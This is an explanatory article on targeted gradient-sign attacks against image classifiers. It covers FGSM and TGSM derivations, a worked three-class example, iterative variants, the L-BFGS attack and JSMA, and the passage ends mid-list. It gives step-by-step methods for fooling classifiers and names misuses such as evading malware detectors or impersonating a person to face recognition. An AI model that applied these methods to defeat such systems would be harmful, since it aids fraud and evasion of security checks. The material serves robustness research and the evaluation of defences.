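# Targeted gradient-sign attacks on classifiers, and how they differ from untargeted attacks

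## What a targeted adversarial example is, and what "harder to defend against" can mean

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, though a person would still give it the original label. In a photograph, the alteration may be a faint pattern over all the pixels, too weak for anyone to notice. An untargeted attack on a picture of a panda succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, such as "gibbon" or "bus". In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses one wrong label beforehand, such as "gibbon", and succeeds only if the model gives that label.

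Researchers have studied both targeted and untargeted attacks since the field took its present form. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, credits Szegedy and colleagues with the term "adversarial example". Szegedy's group used a targeted method, which looked for the smallest change that would move an image into a chosen class. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, which made adversarial examples quick to compute, was untargeted in its original form.

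The literature seems to disagree about whether targeted or untargeted attacks are more troublesome. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in the survey *Adversarial Examples*, call untargeted attacks easier to carry out because more wrong answers count as success. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, argue that it is targeted attacks that a defender cannot block without also destroying the network's capacity to learn. Both claims can be true if "harder" means something different in each, and checking this requires exact definitions.

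### Classifiers, scores and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of K labels. An image is given to it as a list of numbers, called features, with one for each pixel and colour channel. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, so each has 3,072 features. The classifiers discussed here are mostly neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic operations. A network's output depends on a large set of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training.

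The network first computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z_K. A formula named softmax then turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit, since softmax preserves the order. If a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and fox, with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the label is "cat".

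The usual measure of a classifier's error during training is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a stated class. In the example, the loss is 0.41 for cat, 1.41 for dog and 2.41 for fox. Training always uses the correct class, but the formula works for any class, so anyone who can run the network can compute its loss for "fox" on a picture of a cat. Targeted gradient attacks depend on computing the loss for a class other than the correct one.

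The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, each giving the rate at which the loss changes when one number changes slightly. Training uses the slopes for the weights. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* that back-propagation, the procedure that calculates these slopes, also gives the slopes for the input. An attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the picture. Suppose each of the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image has a slope of either 0.05 or −0.05. Moving one feature by 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 changes the loss by only 0.0005. Moving every feature by that amount, each in the direction that helps the attacker, changes the loss by about 1.5 if the slopes stay constant, more than the difference between the cat's loss and the dog's in the example above.

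An untargeted attacker usually uses the gradient to raise the loss for the true class. A targeted attacker uses it to lower the loss for a chosen class, and the Targeted Gradient Sign Method (TGSM) does this in a single step.

### The perturbation budget

Without a limit on the changes, an attacker could paint a dog over a cat, and the model would be right to classify the image as a dog. The definitions therefore include a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which limits the L-infinity norm of the change, meaning the largest change to any single feature. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe it as a limit on how much each pixel can change, with no limit on how many pixels change. For CIFAR-10 the most common budget is 8/255, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026). Screens and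 image files have 256 levels of brightness per colour, so this budget allows a shift of up to eight levels.

Other measures include the L2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the change, and the L0 norm, which counts the pixels changed. All of them are proxies for whether a person would still see the original class. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, concedes that such norms match real threats poorly, but defends their use because a model that fails under these narrow conditions will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. The norm hardly matters for some inputs, such as malicious programs, which an attacker can rewrite as much as they like provided the program still does its damage.

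### The two definitions

Let x be an input, y its true label, f(x) the label that the classifier returns, and x' the altered input. An untargeted attack succeeds when

f(x') ≠ y and ‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

A targeted attack with target t, where t ≠ y, succeeds when

f(x') = t and ‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

Both definitions also require that a person would still label x' as y.

The current official US wording comes from the March 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2. In it, Vassilev and colleagues call an attack targeted if "the adversarial example's class is selected by the attacker", and untargeted if the examples are "misclassified to any other incorrect class". These definitions agree with the formulas, but don't specify the size of the change. The document is less consistent elsewhere. Its general introduction to evasion attacks, which alter the inputs of a trained model, describes adversarial examples as samples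 that the attacker can move into any class they choose, which is the targeted case, but its glossary requires only misclassification or misbehaviour.

Papers also differ on which label the model's answer must differ from to count as wrong. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) uses the model's own answer on the clean input, so success means f(x') ≠ f(x), while *SDM* (2026) uses the true label, as the formulas above do. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) discuss a third option in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, which is to use the true label of the altered input. They observe that the three definitions nearly coincide for an accurate classifier and a small budget, because the model is usually right about x and a small change doesn't alter the true label.

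The variants differ on inputs that the model misclassifies before any attack. Such an input counts as an untargeted success, without any change, if success is measured against the true label. Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier is right 80% of the time, an attacker who may take the easiest wrong class doesn't need to change the other 20% of inputs. Many experimenters therefore attack only the inputs that the model classifies correctly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do this, then calculate the robust accuracy, the share of all inputs still classified correctly under attack, by multiplying the clean accuracy by one minus the attack's success rate. A model with 90% clean accuracy that loses half of its correct answers to an attack has a robust accuracy of 45%. Two papers can report different success rates for the same attack on the same model if only one counts the original mistakes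 as successes.

### Who chooses the target, and how

In a real attack, the attacker's purpose determines the target. Xu and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who wants a credit-scoring model to classify him as a highly creditworthy client; being misclassified as a different kind of bad risk would not help him. Yuan and colleagues use face recognition, where the same disguise can serve a targeted or an untargeted attack. Someone who wants to pass as a particular authorised user needs a targeted attack (impersonation), while someone who only wants to avoid recognition needs an untargeted one (dodging). In malware detection, as Carlini and colleagues note, the defender may care about only one kind of error, a malicious program that the detector classifies as benign.

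Many attackers' goals fall between the two definitions. An attacker who wants a car to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign may accept any speed limit, which is perhaps eight of a few dozen wrong labels. One can describe every such case by the set of labels the attacker would accept. This set contains one label for a targeted attack and all K − 1 wrong labels for an untargeted attack.

A researcher who attacks thousands of test images has no such purpose and needs a rule for choosing targets. One rule picks a wrong label at random. Another picks the least-likely class, the one the model gives the lowest probability on the clean input. This is usually a severe test because the model starts so far from the desired answer. A third picks the runner-up, the class with the second-highest probability. Carlini and Wagner attack every wrong class when the computation is feasible, and report results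 for the easiest and hardest targets alongside those for a random one.

The runner-up tends to be an easy target, but not necessarily the easiest. The difficulty depends on both the true class's lead over the target and how quickly a change to the input can reduce that lead. Suppose the true class leads the runner-up by 1 logit and a third class by 3. If the best available change closes the gap to the runner-up at 10 logits per unit of budget and the gap to the third class at 60, the attacker can reach the third class with a budget just above 0.05 but needs a budget above 0.1 to reach the runner-up.

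Some pairs of classes are also more vulnerable than others. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) found that dog and cat were one such pair, and that when a class's images are easy to push into other classes, it is probably about as easy to push other images into that class. An average over random targets hides these differences. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore report the average over all pairs of true class and target separately from the result for the most difficult pair. Comparing published target match rates (the share of attacked inputs that the model assigns to the chosen class) tells readers little unless they know how the targets were chosen.

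A targeted attack can also miss its target and still cause a misclassification. In the one-pixel study, some images that the attack aimed at one wrong class ended up in another. The study did not count them as targeted successes, which is correct by its own definition. However, a defence can push the target match rate close to zero while the model still misclassifies most of the attacked inputs, so a careful experiment on targeted attacks reports both the target match rate and the robust accuracy.

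### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients. NIST's category also includes knowledge of the training data. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming this much knowledge on the basis of Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A model that withstands white-box attackers also withstands those who know less, but the reverse isn't necessarily true.

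A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model but may have query access, which means submitting inputs and reading the outputs. Some services return a score for each class, from which the attacker can estimate the gradient by trying different inputs, while others return only the final label. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The attacker can instead compute gradients on a surrogate model, whose internals are visible, and use them to build an adversarial example. The example transfers if the hidden model also misclassifies it. For a targeted attack, the hidden model must make the same mistake as the surrogate, rather than just any mistake as in an untargeted attack.

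### What follows from the definitions alone

Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, whatever the model or defence. If x' is a targeted success, then f(x') = t, which differs from y, and the change lies within the same budget. The converse is false whenever there are more than two classes, because an untargeted success may land in any wrong class. With exactly two classes there is only one wrong class, so the attacks are identical, as Yuan and colleagues note.

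The untargeted successes for an input are the union of the targeted successes for its K − 1 wrong classes. Carlini and Wagner make the same point when they describe an untargeted attack as a quicker, and often less accurate, way to run a targeted attack on each class and keep the closest result. They also call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful", which can mislead. They mean that an untargeted success gives the attacker less control, not that there are fewer successes.

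An ideal attacker finds an adversarial example whenever one exists within the perturbation budget. If the ideal untargeted attacker fails on an input, the model classifies every point within the budget around that input correctly, so every targeted attacker fails there too. Robust accuracy against the ideal untargeted attacker therefore cannot exceed robust accuracy against the ideal targeted one.

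The size of the gap is another matter. Let u be the share of inputs on which the ideal untargeted attacker succeeds, and m the share on which an ideal attacker with a randomly drawn target succeeds. Each input counted in u has at least one wrong class within reach, and a random draw picks that class with a probability of at least 1/(K − 1). Hence

u / (K − 1) ≤ m ≤ u.

With ten classes and u at 90%, m can lie anywhere from 10% to 90%. With the thousand classes of ImageNet, the large photograph collection used in much of this research, the lower limit falls to about 0.09%. Only experiments can establish where m lies within that range. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the extra change needed to reach a chosen class on three image collections and report that it is modest. Geometry gives some reason to expect a low m, since the region of inputs that a model assigns to one class may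 be a tiny part of the whole, while the regions of all the wrong classes together normally fill more than half of it. But volume across the whole input space is a poor guide to what lies close to a given photograph.

The argument still holds in most more complicated settings, such as when the defender adds a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. Success then means "wrong and accepted", and the targeted successes are still a subset of the untargeted ones. The argument requires that both attacks be compared on the same model and inputs with the same budget, and that untargeted success be judged against the true label. If untargeted success is instead defined as f(x') ≠ f(x), a clean input that the model already assigns to t counts as a targeted success without any change, but not as an untargeted one.

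### Why experiments can come out the other way

Computing the exact robust accuracy of a network is intractable in general. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that for the usual norms it is NP-hard even with a single layer, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Real attacks are searches that can fail even when an adversarial example exists. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* concludes that any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one, since a stronger attack may be found later.

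An ideal untargeted attack succeeds at least as often as an ideal targeted one, but measured results need not follow that order. An untargeted search that tries to increase the loss of the true class stalls where that loss is flat. A targeted search on the same image may still make progress there, because it follows the loss of a different class. Evaluators therefore use targeted attacks even when they are measuring general robustness. AutoAttack, a widely used test that Croce and Hein published in 2020, runs four main attacks, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists two of them as targeted, although the test measures only whether the model can be made to err.

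Suppose an untargeted algorithm fools a model on 5% of inputs, and a targeted algorithm with the same perturbation budget reaches its chosen class on 60%. The model is then vulnerable to untargeted attacks on at least 60% of inputs, because every targeted success is also a wrong answer within the budget. The untargeted algorithm missed most of these errors, so its 5% success rate does not show that the model resists untargeted attacks.

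### Three meanings of "harder to defend against"

One meaning of "harder to defend against" is that the attacker succeeds more often. By the inclusion argument, targeted attacks are not harder to defend against in this sense if both attackers are ideal. It remains open how much less often the targeted attacker succeeds, and whether the available algorithms reverse the order in practice. White-box tests on adversarially trained models (models whose training included adversarial examples made against them) measure success rates directly under a fixed perturbation budget. Experiments on transfer and on commercial systems also measure success rates, but in conditions where the attacker cannot see the gradient. Other experiments measure the smallest change needed to reach a chosen class instead of how often an attack succeeds.

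"Harder to defend against" can also mean that a particular defence fails against targeted attacks but appears to stop untargeted ones. Katzir and Elovici make a claim of this kind about defensive distillation, a training method that shrinks the loss gradient of the true class until it is often too small for a computer's ordinary arithmetic to represent. They hold that the method is highly effective against untargeted attacks and unsuitable against targeted ones. But if a targeted attack succeeds within the budget, untargeted adversarial examples also exist within it, and the defence has stopped only the algorithms that used the vanished gradient to search for them. This is called gradient masking, and Carlini and colleagues warn that it can make a gradient-based attack fail without shrinking the space of adversarial examples. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) recount in *Adversarial Examples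 in Modern Machine Learning* that several defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 relied on gradient masking, and that researchers circumvented them shortly after the acceptance decision.

Defenders can still learn something useful by comparing targeted and untargeted attacks against the same defence, and either kind may be harder to stop. The formal argument about distillation and the loss gradient is the main evidence that some defences fail against targeted attacks in particular. The opposite pattern is more likely to appear in tests of image transformations, detectors and deliberate traps for attackers, because a defence that disrupts a targeted attack may prevent the attacker's chosen classification but still leave the model with a different wrong answer.

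Finally, "harder" can refer to the damage a successful attack does. A successful targeted attack gives the attacker the outcome he wanted, such as a loan, a way past a malware scanner or another person's identity. Many untargeted successes are nearly harmless, as when a photo album files a dog under cats. Suppose, with invented figures, that a targeted attack works 5% of the time and causes a loss of 100 when it does, while an untargeted one works 60% of the time and causes a loss of 1. The expected loss per attempt is 5 for the targeted attack and 0.6 for the untargeted one. Targeting has no such advantage for someone evading a face-recognition camera, because any wrong name serves him equally well. Success rates alone therefore can't show which attack is worse. Tests on commercial systems come closest, because they show how often an outsider can get a chosen answer from a product people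 use, but the value of that answer depends on what the product decides.

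## How the Targeted Gradient Sign Method works

The Targeted Gradient Sign Method (TGSM) and FGSM, the untargeted method on which it is based, each take a single step that raises some features by ε and lowers the others by ε. Let J(x, c) = −log p_c be the cross-entropy loss of class c on input x, and let ∇J(x, c) be its gradient with respect to the features of x. With true class y and target t, the two attacks are:

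FGSM: x' = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

TGSM: x' = x − ε · sign(∇J(x, t))

The sign function replaces every slope in the gradient with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero.

### Where the sign comes from

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived FGSM by linearising the loss, which means pretending that each slope stays the same however far the features move. If g₁ to gₙ are the slopes at x, and δ₁ to δₙ the changes to the features, then

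J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

An untargeted attacker wants to make this sum as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. The limit applies to each feature separately, so the attacker can maximise each term on its own. This means raising the feature by ε if its slope is positive and lowering it by ε if its slope is negative, however steep the slope is. Either way, the feature adds ε|gᵢ| to the predicted loss. The best change is therefore δ = ε · sign(g), and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes.

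The method uses the sign of the gradient because the L-infinity norm limits each feature's change separately. A limit on the Euclidean length of the change would apply to all the features together, and the best change would be ε · g/‖g‖₂, which moves features with steeper slopes further.

A targeted attacker minimises the same kind of sum for the target's loss, so each feature moves against the sign of its gradient, giving δ = −ε · sign(∇J(x, t)). Xu and colleagues describe the targeted method as one step of gradient descent on the target's loss.

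TGSM differs from FGSM in both the class and the sign, and changing only one makes the attack useless. A plus sign with the target class pushes the image away from the target, while a minus sign with the true class makes the model more confident in the right answer. This mistake is easy to make. In one version of their paper, Carlini and Wagner describe the label in the formula as the target but print a plus sign and explain the step as maximising the loss. That formula works as an attack only if the label is the image's true class.

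Both methods need only one run of back-propagation. TGSM doesn't require the attacker to know the true class, since y isn't in its formula. It also works on models that return more than one label. *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) applies both attacks to TrOCR, a network that reads text from images and returns a sequence of tokens. The loss is the sum of the tokens' cross-entropy losses, so the target is a whole piece of text that the attacker chooses.

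### How good the straight-line approximation is

For logistic regression, a classifier with two classes and a linear score, FGSM finds the most damaging change within the budget, because the gradient of the loss points in the same direction at every input. Goodfellow's group trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% after an FGSM step of 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

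Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the method to work, because designers prefer nearly linear components, which are easy to train. They also calculated how tiny changes add up. If a linear score has n weights of average size m, the sign step changes it by εmn. In their best-known demonstration, on the GoogLeNet network, ε was 0.007, about the smallest brightness difference an ordinary image file can record.

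*Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) argues that replacing the slopes with their signs makes attacks biased and inefficient, because discarding the slopes' sizes makes the resulting change point in a different direction from the true gradient. The paper proposes a substitute for the sign operation that adds almost no computation, and tests it on both untargeted and targeted attacks. This criticism is consistent with the derivation above, which shows that the sign step is the best one under an L-infinity limit if the loss is linear and the attacker takes a single step. The criticism matters more when the attacker takes many small steps, because early on the total change is far from the limit and the attacker can follow the gradient more closely.

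### What each gradient contains

The loss depends on all the logits, since softmax divides by a sum over every class. Differentiating −log p_c gives

∇J(x, c) = Σₖ pₖ∇zₖ − ∇z_c = Σₖ≠c pₖ(∇zₖ − ∇z_c).

The second form follows from the first because the probabilities add up to one. Each term in the second form is a direction that raises another class k relative to c, weighted by the probability of k.

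FGSM sets c to the true class and goes up this gradient:

∇J(x, y) = Σⱼ≠y pⱼ(∇zⱼ − ∇z_y).

The wrong classes with the highest probabilities contribute most to the sum, so although FGSM has no target, in practice it mostly pushes the input towards those classes. For a photograph of a husky, these are likely to be other breeds of sled dog.

TGSM sets c to the target and goes down the gradient, which reverses each difference:

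−∇J(x, t) = Σₖ≠t pₖ(∇z_t − ∇zₖ).

Each term now raises the target relative to some other class. If the model is confident in the true class, p_y is close to one and the other terms nearly vanish, so the direction is roughly ∇z_t − ∇z_y. The attack then mainly raises the target's logit and lowers the true class's logit.

The gradients also differ in size. The weights in FGSM's sum add up to 1 − p_y, so the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. In TGSM's sum they add up to 1 − p_t, which is close to one for an unlikely target. The sign function normally removes this difference, but it can't recover a gradient that has been rounded to zero. This is why FGSM fails against some distilled networks on which TGSM still works.

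With only two classes, FGSM's gradient is p_t(∇z_t − ∇z_y) and TGSM's direction is p_y(∇z_t − ∇z_y). These have the same signs, so the two attacks produce the same image.

### A worked example with three classes

Consider a classifier with four features and three classes: cat, dog and truck. For the original image, a cat, the logits are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −2 for truck. The logits are linear in the features, with these weights:

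- cat: (0, 0, 0, 0)
- dog: (1, −1, 2, 0)
- truck: (−1, −2, 1, 2)

The zeros for cat simplify the arithmetic without making the case special, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. After a change of (δ₁, δ₂, δ₃, δ₄), the logits are

cat = 2

dog = 1 + δ₁ − δ₂ + 2δ₃

truck = −2 − δ₁ − 2δ₂ + δ₃ + 2δ₄.

On the original image, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.72 for cat, 0.27 for dog and 0.01 for truck. FGSM's gradient is therefore

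0.27 × (1, −1, 2, 0) + 0.01 × (−1, −2, 1, 2) ≈ (0.25, −0.29, 0.54, 0.03).

The dog class supplies about 95% of the weight in this sum. The signs are (+, −, +, +), so FGSM raises the first, third and fourth features and lowers the second. The dog logit becomes 1 + 4ε and overtakes the cat logit once ε exceeds 0.25. The truck logit becomes −2 + 4ε, which is always 3 below the dog logit, so FGSM can't make the classifier predict "truck" for this image at any ε.

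TGSM towards truck goes in the direction

0.72 × (−1, −2, 1, 2) + 0.27 × (−2, −1, −1, 2) ≈ (−1.25, −1.71, 0.46, 1.97).

The first vector is truck's weights minus cat's, and the second is truck's weights minus dog's. The signs are (−, −, +, +), the same as for truck minus cat alone. The truck logit becomes −2 + 6ε. But the dog logit also rises, to 1 + 2ε, because the step increases the third feature, on which dog has its largest weight.

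| Attack | ε | Cat | Dog | Truck | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 1 | −2 | cat |
| FGSM | 0.3 | 2 | 2.2 | −0.8 | dog |
| TGSM towards truck | 0.3 | 2 | 1.6 | −0.2 | cat |
| TGSM towards truck | 0.6 | 2 | 2.2 | 1.6 | dog |
| TGSM towards truck | 0.8 | 2 | 2.6 | 2.8 | truck |

At a budget of ε = 0.3, the untargeted attack succeeds, but the targeted one leaves the label unchanged. At 0.6, TGSM changes the prediction to "dog", which would count as a success for an untargeted attack but not for one targeting "truck". The score for truck exceeds the score for cat once ε passes about 0.67, but it doesn't exceed the score for dog until ε passes 0.75. The targeted attack therefore needs three times the budget of the untargeted one.

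Part of that budget is unnecessary. A successful change must put truck ahead of both cat and dog. Raising the third feature helps truck against cat but hurts it against dog. The other three features can help against both, so the best attack changes each of them by the full ε. If s is the change to the third feature, truck leads cat by −4 + 5ε + s and leads dog by −3 + 5ε − s. For both leads to be positive, their sum, −7 + 10ε, must be positive, so ε must exceed 0.70. At that threshold, s is 0.5, which is below the limit of 0.70.

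For ε between 0.70 and 0.75, a targeted adversarial example exists but TGSM does not find it. It fails because the loss is curved, even though the logits in this example are exactly linear. Softmax changes the weights of the rival classes as the image changes, but a single step uses only the weights from the original image. Dropping the sign would not help here, because a step proportional to the slopes, scaled so that the largest change equals ε, gets the image classified as truck only when ε exceeds 0.87.

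Goodfellow and colleagues described the same hazard in an appendix, where they used a gradient step to turn random noise into images that a network would assign to a chosen CIFAR-10 class. One step always succeeded for frogs and trucks but worked only 24.7% of the time for airplanes, and the average over the ten classes was 75.3%. They warned that the success rate might fall with more classes, since the step is then more likely to raise the score of a different class by accident. The network's mistakes on unaltered noise were a poor guide to which classes were easy to produce. It classified about half of its confident mistakes as frogs and none as trucks, yet trucks were as easy to produce as frogs.

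An attacker without a fixed budget can try larger and larger values of ε along the same direction. Carlini and Wagner propose this for FGSM and call it the "gradient-sign ray method", which looks for the smallest ε that changes the label. In the truck example, the same search with "truck" as the required label stops just above 0.75. It can't find the better solution at 0.70 because it lies in a different direction.

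### Many small steps instead of one

The remedy is to recompute the gradient along the way. Iterated TGSM takes a target t, a budget ε, a small step size α and a number of steps N, and works as follows:

1. Start with the original image, x₀ = x.
2. Compute the gradient of the target's loss at the current image, ∇J(xₙ, t).
3. Move every feature by α against the sign of its slope, which gives xₙ − α · sign(∇J(xₙ, t)).
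4. Clip the result. Any feature that is now more than ε from its value in the original image goes back to the limit, and any feature outside the valid range of brightness goes back to the end of that range. The clipped image is xₙ₊₁.
5. Return to step 2 until N steps are complete.

The clipping in step 4 limits each pixel's change from the original image, not from the previous step, so the total change never exceeds the budget however many steps the attacker takes. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a pixel that starts at 250 with a budget of 16 must stay between 234 and 255.

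In the truck example, a budget of 0.72 is below the 0.75 that a single step needs. One TGSM step of 0.72 gives logits of 2 for cat, 2.44 for dog and 2.32 for truck, so the label is "dog". The same budget can be split into six steps of 0.12. The first, second and fourth features then move in the same direction at every step and end at their limits. The third feature moves against the slope of the truck loss, which is p_dog − p_cat, so the attack raises it while cat is ahead of dog and lowers it once dog is ahead. After four steps the third feature has risen by 0.48 and the dog logit is 1.96, just below cat. The fifth step raises the feature to 0.60 and the dog logit to 2.2, so the sixth step brings the feature back to 0.48. The final logits are 2 for cat, 1.96 for dog and 2.08 for truck, so the label is "truck", as the attack intended.

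The correction keeps the dog and cat scores roughly equal, as the best possible change requires. This balance is not perfectly stable, because each step has a fixed size. A seventh step would raise the third feature to 0.60 again and leave truck and dog tied at 2.2. An attacker can avoid this by taking smaller steps or by stopping as soon as the model gives the chosen label.

In a deep network, the slopes of the logits also change as the image changes, which is a second reason to recompute the gradient. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the small steps as following the nonlinear loss in a series of short straight lines, so that the attack can succeed with a smaller total change. The attack can still fail, because each step uses only local slopes.

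### The iterative least-likely class method

The iterative form comes from *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), which tests whether adversarial images still fool Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, after they are printed and photographed. The paper first extends FGSM into the basic iterative method, which repeats small untargeted steps with clipping. The targeted counterpart, the iterative least-likely class method, uses the algorithm above with the least-likely class as the target.

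They added a target because of the kind of mistake that untargeted attacks produce. They considered these attacks sufficient for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and for CIFAR-10, because both have few classes, all clearly distinct. ImageNet contains many classes that differ only slightly, and an untargeted attack there may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. This can happen because a similar breed is usually among the most likely wrong classes, which dominate FGSM's gradient under the softmax formula. The least-likely class is normally very different from the true one, so a successful attack that targets it makes the network mistake a dog for something like an airplane.

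The method can target a very improbable class because it uses the logarithm of the probability. The gradient of p_t equals p_t times the gradient of log p_t, so for a class with a probability of one in a billion, the gradient of p_t is about a billion times smaller. Both gradients have the same signs in exact arithmetic, but the logarithm keeps the numbers large enough for a computer to handle reliably.

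Kurakin and colleagues measured brightness on a scale from 0 to 255 and set α to 1, so each step changed every pixel value by one level. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for a budget of 8, 20 for a budget of 16 and 36 for a budget of 32. A pixel value that always moves in the same direction needs ε steps to reach its limit, so this formula leaves two to four spare steps at these budgets. They chose it by rule of thumb, to let the attack reach the edge of the budget without too much computation. Even so, at a budget of 16, attacking all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set takes a million gradient computations, compared with 50,000 for the one-step method.

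The extra computation also makes the change less visible. A one-step attack moves practically every pixel value by the full ε, and when ε is large the noise hides the picture's content even from people. The iterative methods made finer changes that left the image recognisable, and they didn't always use the full budget. In the truck example, the third feature ends at 0.48, below its limit of 0.72.

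*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that the iterative method makes the network misclassify more than 99% of images. This figure counts any wrong label as a success, so it doesn't measure how often the network gave the target label. The physical-world paper likewise reports how often the network still gave the correct label, although the method was meant to control which mistake the network makes.

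Later experimenters often chose simpler targets. For handwritten digits, Ross and Doshi-Velez frequently added one to the true label, so the target for a 3 was 4 and the target for a 9 was 0. *Beyond cross-entropy* (2020) uses the same rule in a five-step attack called TGSM-5 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets. The rule is easy to reproduce, but it tests only one target for each true class. The order of the classes in CIFAR-10 is arbitrary, so the rule pairs airplanes with automobiles, which look fairly different, and automobiles with birds, which look even more different.

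### Where the name comes from

The idea behind TGSM appeared before the name did, in a 2014 appendix on random noise by Goodfellow and colleagues. The appendix shows images made by taking a gradient-sign step that raises the probability of "airplane". TGSM takes the same step to lower −log p_t, because the gradients of p_t and log p_t have the same signs. But the images began as noise and had no true class, so they aren't adversarial examples in the sense used here.

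The rest of the method comes from the two papers that Kurakin's group published in 2016. The physical-world paper gives the iterative form, with the least-likely class as its target. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* gives the one-step formula for any target, under the heading "one-step target class methods". In that paper, Kurakin and colleagues call the one-step attack "step l.l." when the target is the least-likely class and "step rnd." when it is a random one. They call the iterative version "iter. l.l.".

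The name "Targeted Gradient Sign Method" (TGSM) seems to have first appeared in Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017). They give the one-step formula, add that the attack can also be performed iteratively, and credit it to the physical-world paper. That paper is the source of the idea, but it states the targeted attack only in iterative form. Ross's 2018 master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, repeats the definition and the credit. Katzir and Elovici adopted the name in 2019 for the same one-step formula.

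Most researchers never adopted the name "TGSM". The 2018 survey *Security Matters* calls the attack "targeted FGSM" in both its one-step and iterative forms. Xu and colleagues list the targeted and untargeted formulas under FGSM, and the study of text recognition treats the targeted formula as another way to use FGSM. A reader who searches only for "TGSM" will therefore miss much of the evidence on this attack, including the experiments by the group that introduced it.

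## Other methods that aim at a chosen class, and how far they must move the input

TGSM fixes the size of the change and lowers the target class's loss as far as it can in one step. Most other targeted attacks look for the smallest change that produces the chosen label, so their results are distances rather than success rates. Comparing the distance to a chosen class with the distance to the nearest wrong class shows how much further a targeted attacker has to move the input than an untargeted one.

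### The L-BFGS attack

The oldest of these methods comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a year before FGSM. They wanted the change δ with the smallest L2 norm for which f(x + δ) = t, with every pixel still between 0 and 1. An optimiser can't use the condition f(x + δ) = t directly, because a label jumps from one class to another and has no slope to follow. They therefore replaced it with the target's loss:

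minimise c · ‖δ‖ + J(x + δ, t), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The first term penalises distance, and the second is the same loss that TGSM lowers. The method takes its name from L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how the gradient is changing. If c is too high, the image barely moves and keeps its label, while a low c changes the image more than necessary, so the attacker solves the problem for one value of c after another. Because c multiplies the distance, the smallest change comes from the largest c that still produces the target, although the paper describes the search as one for the smallest successful c.

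With this method, Szegedy and colleagues made AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, label randomly chosen photographs as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 levels in an image file. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On MNIST, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left it at 51%.

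### The Jacobian-based saliency map attack

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) presents the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which tries to change as few pixels as possible, that is, to keep the L0 norm of the change small. JSMA may turn a black pixel white but leaves most of the image unchanged, whereas TGSM changes nearly every pixel slightly.

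The Jacobian is a table of slopes with one entry for each combination of feature and class. Let aᵢ be the slope of the target's score with respect to feature i, and bᵢ the sum of the slopes of all the other classes' scores. The saliency of the feature is

S(i) = 0 if aᵢ < 0 or bᵢ > 0

S(i) = aᵢ · |bᵢ| otherwise.

A pixel has a high saliency if brightening it raises the target's score and lowers the total of the others. Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack applies the rule to pairs. In an example from the paper, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Each fails the test on its own. Together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, which passes with a saliency of about 26.6. The attack then runs as follows:

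1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Add up a and b for every pair of pixels still available, and pick the pair with the highest saliency.
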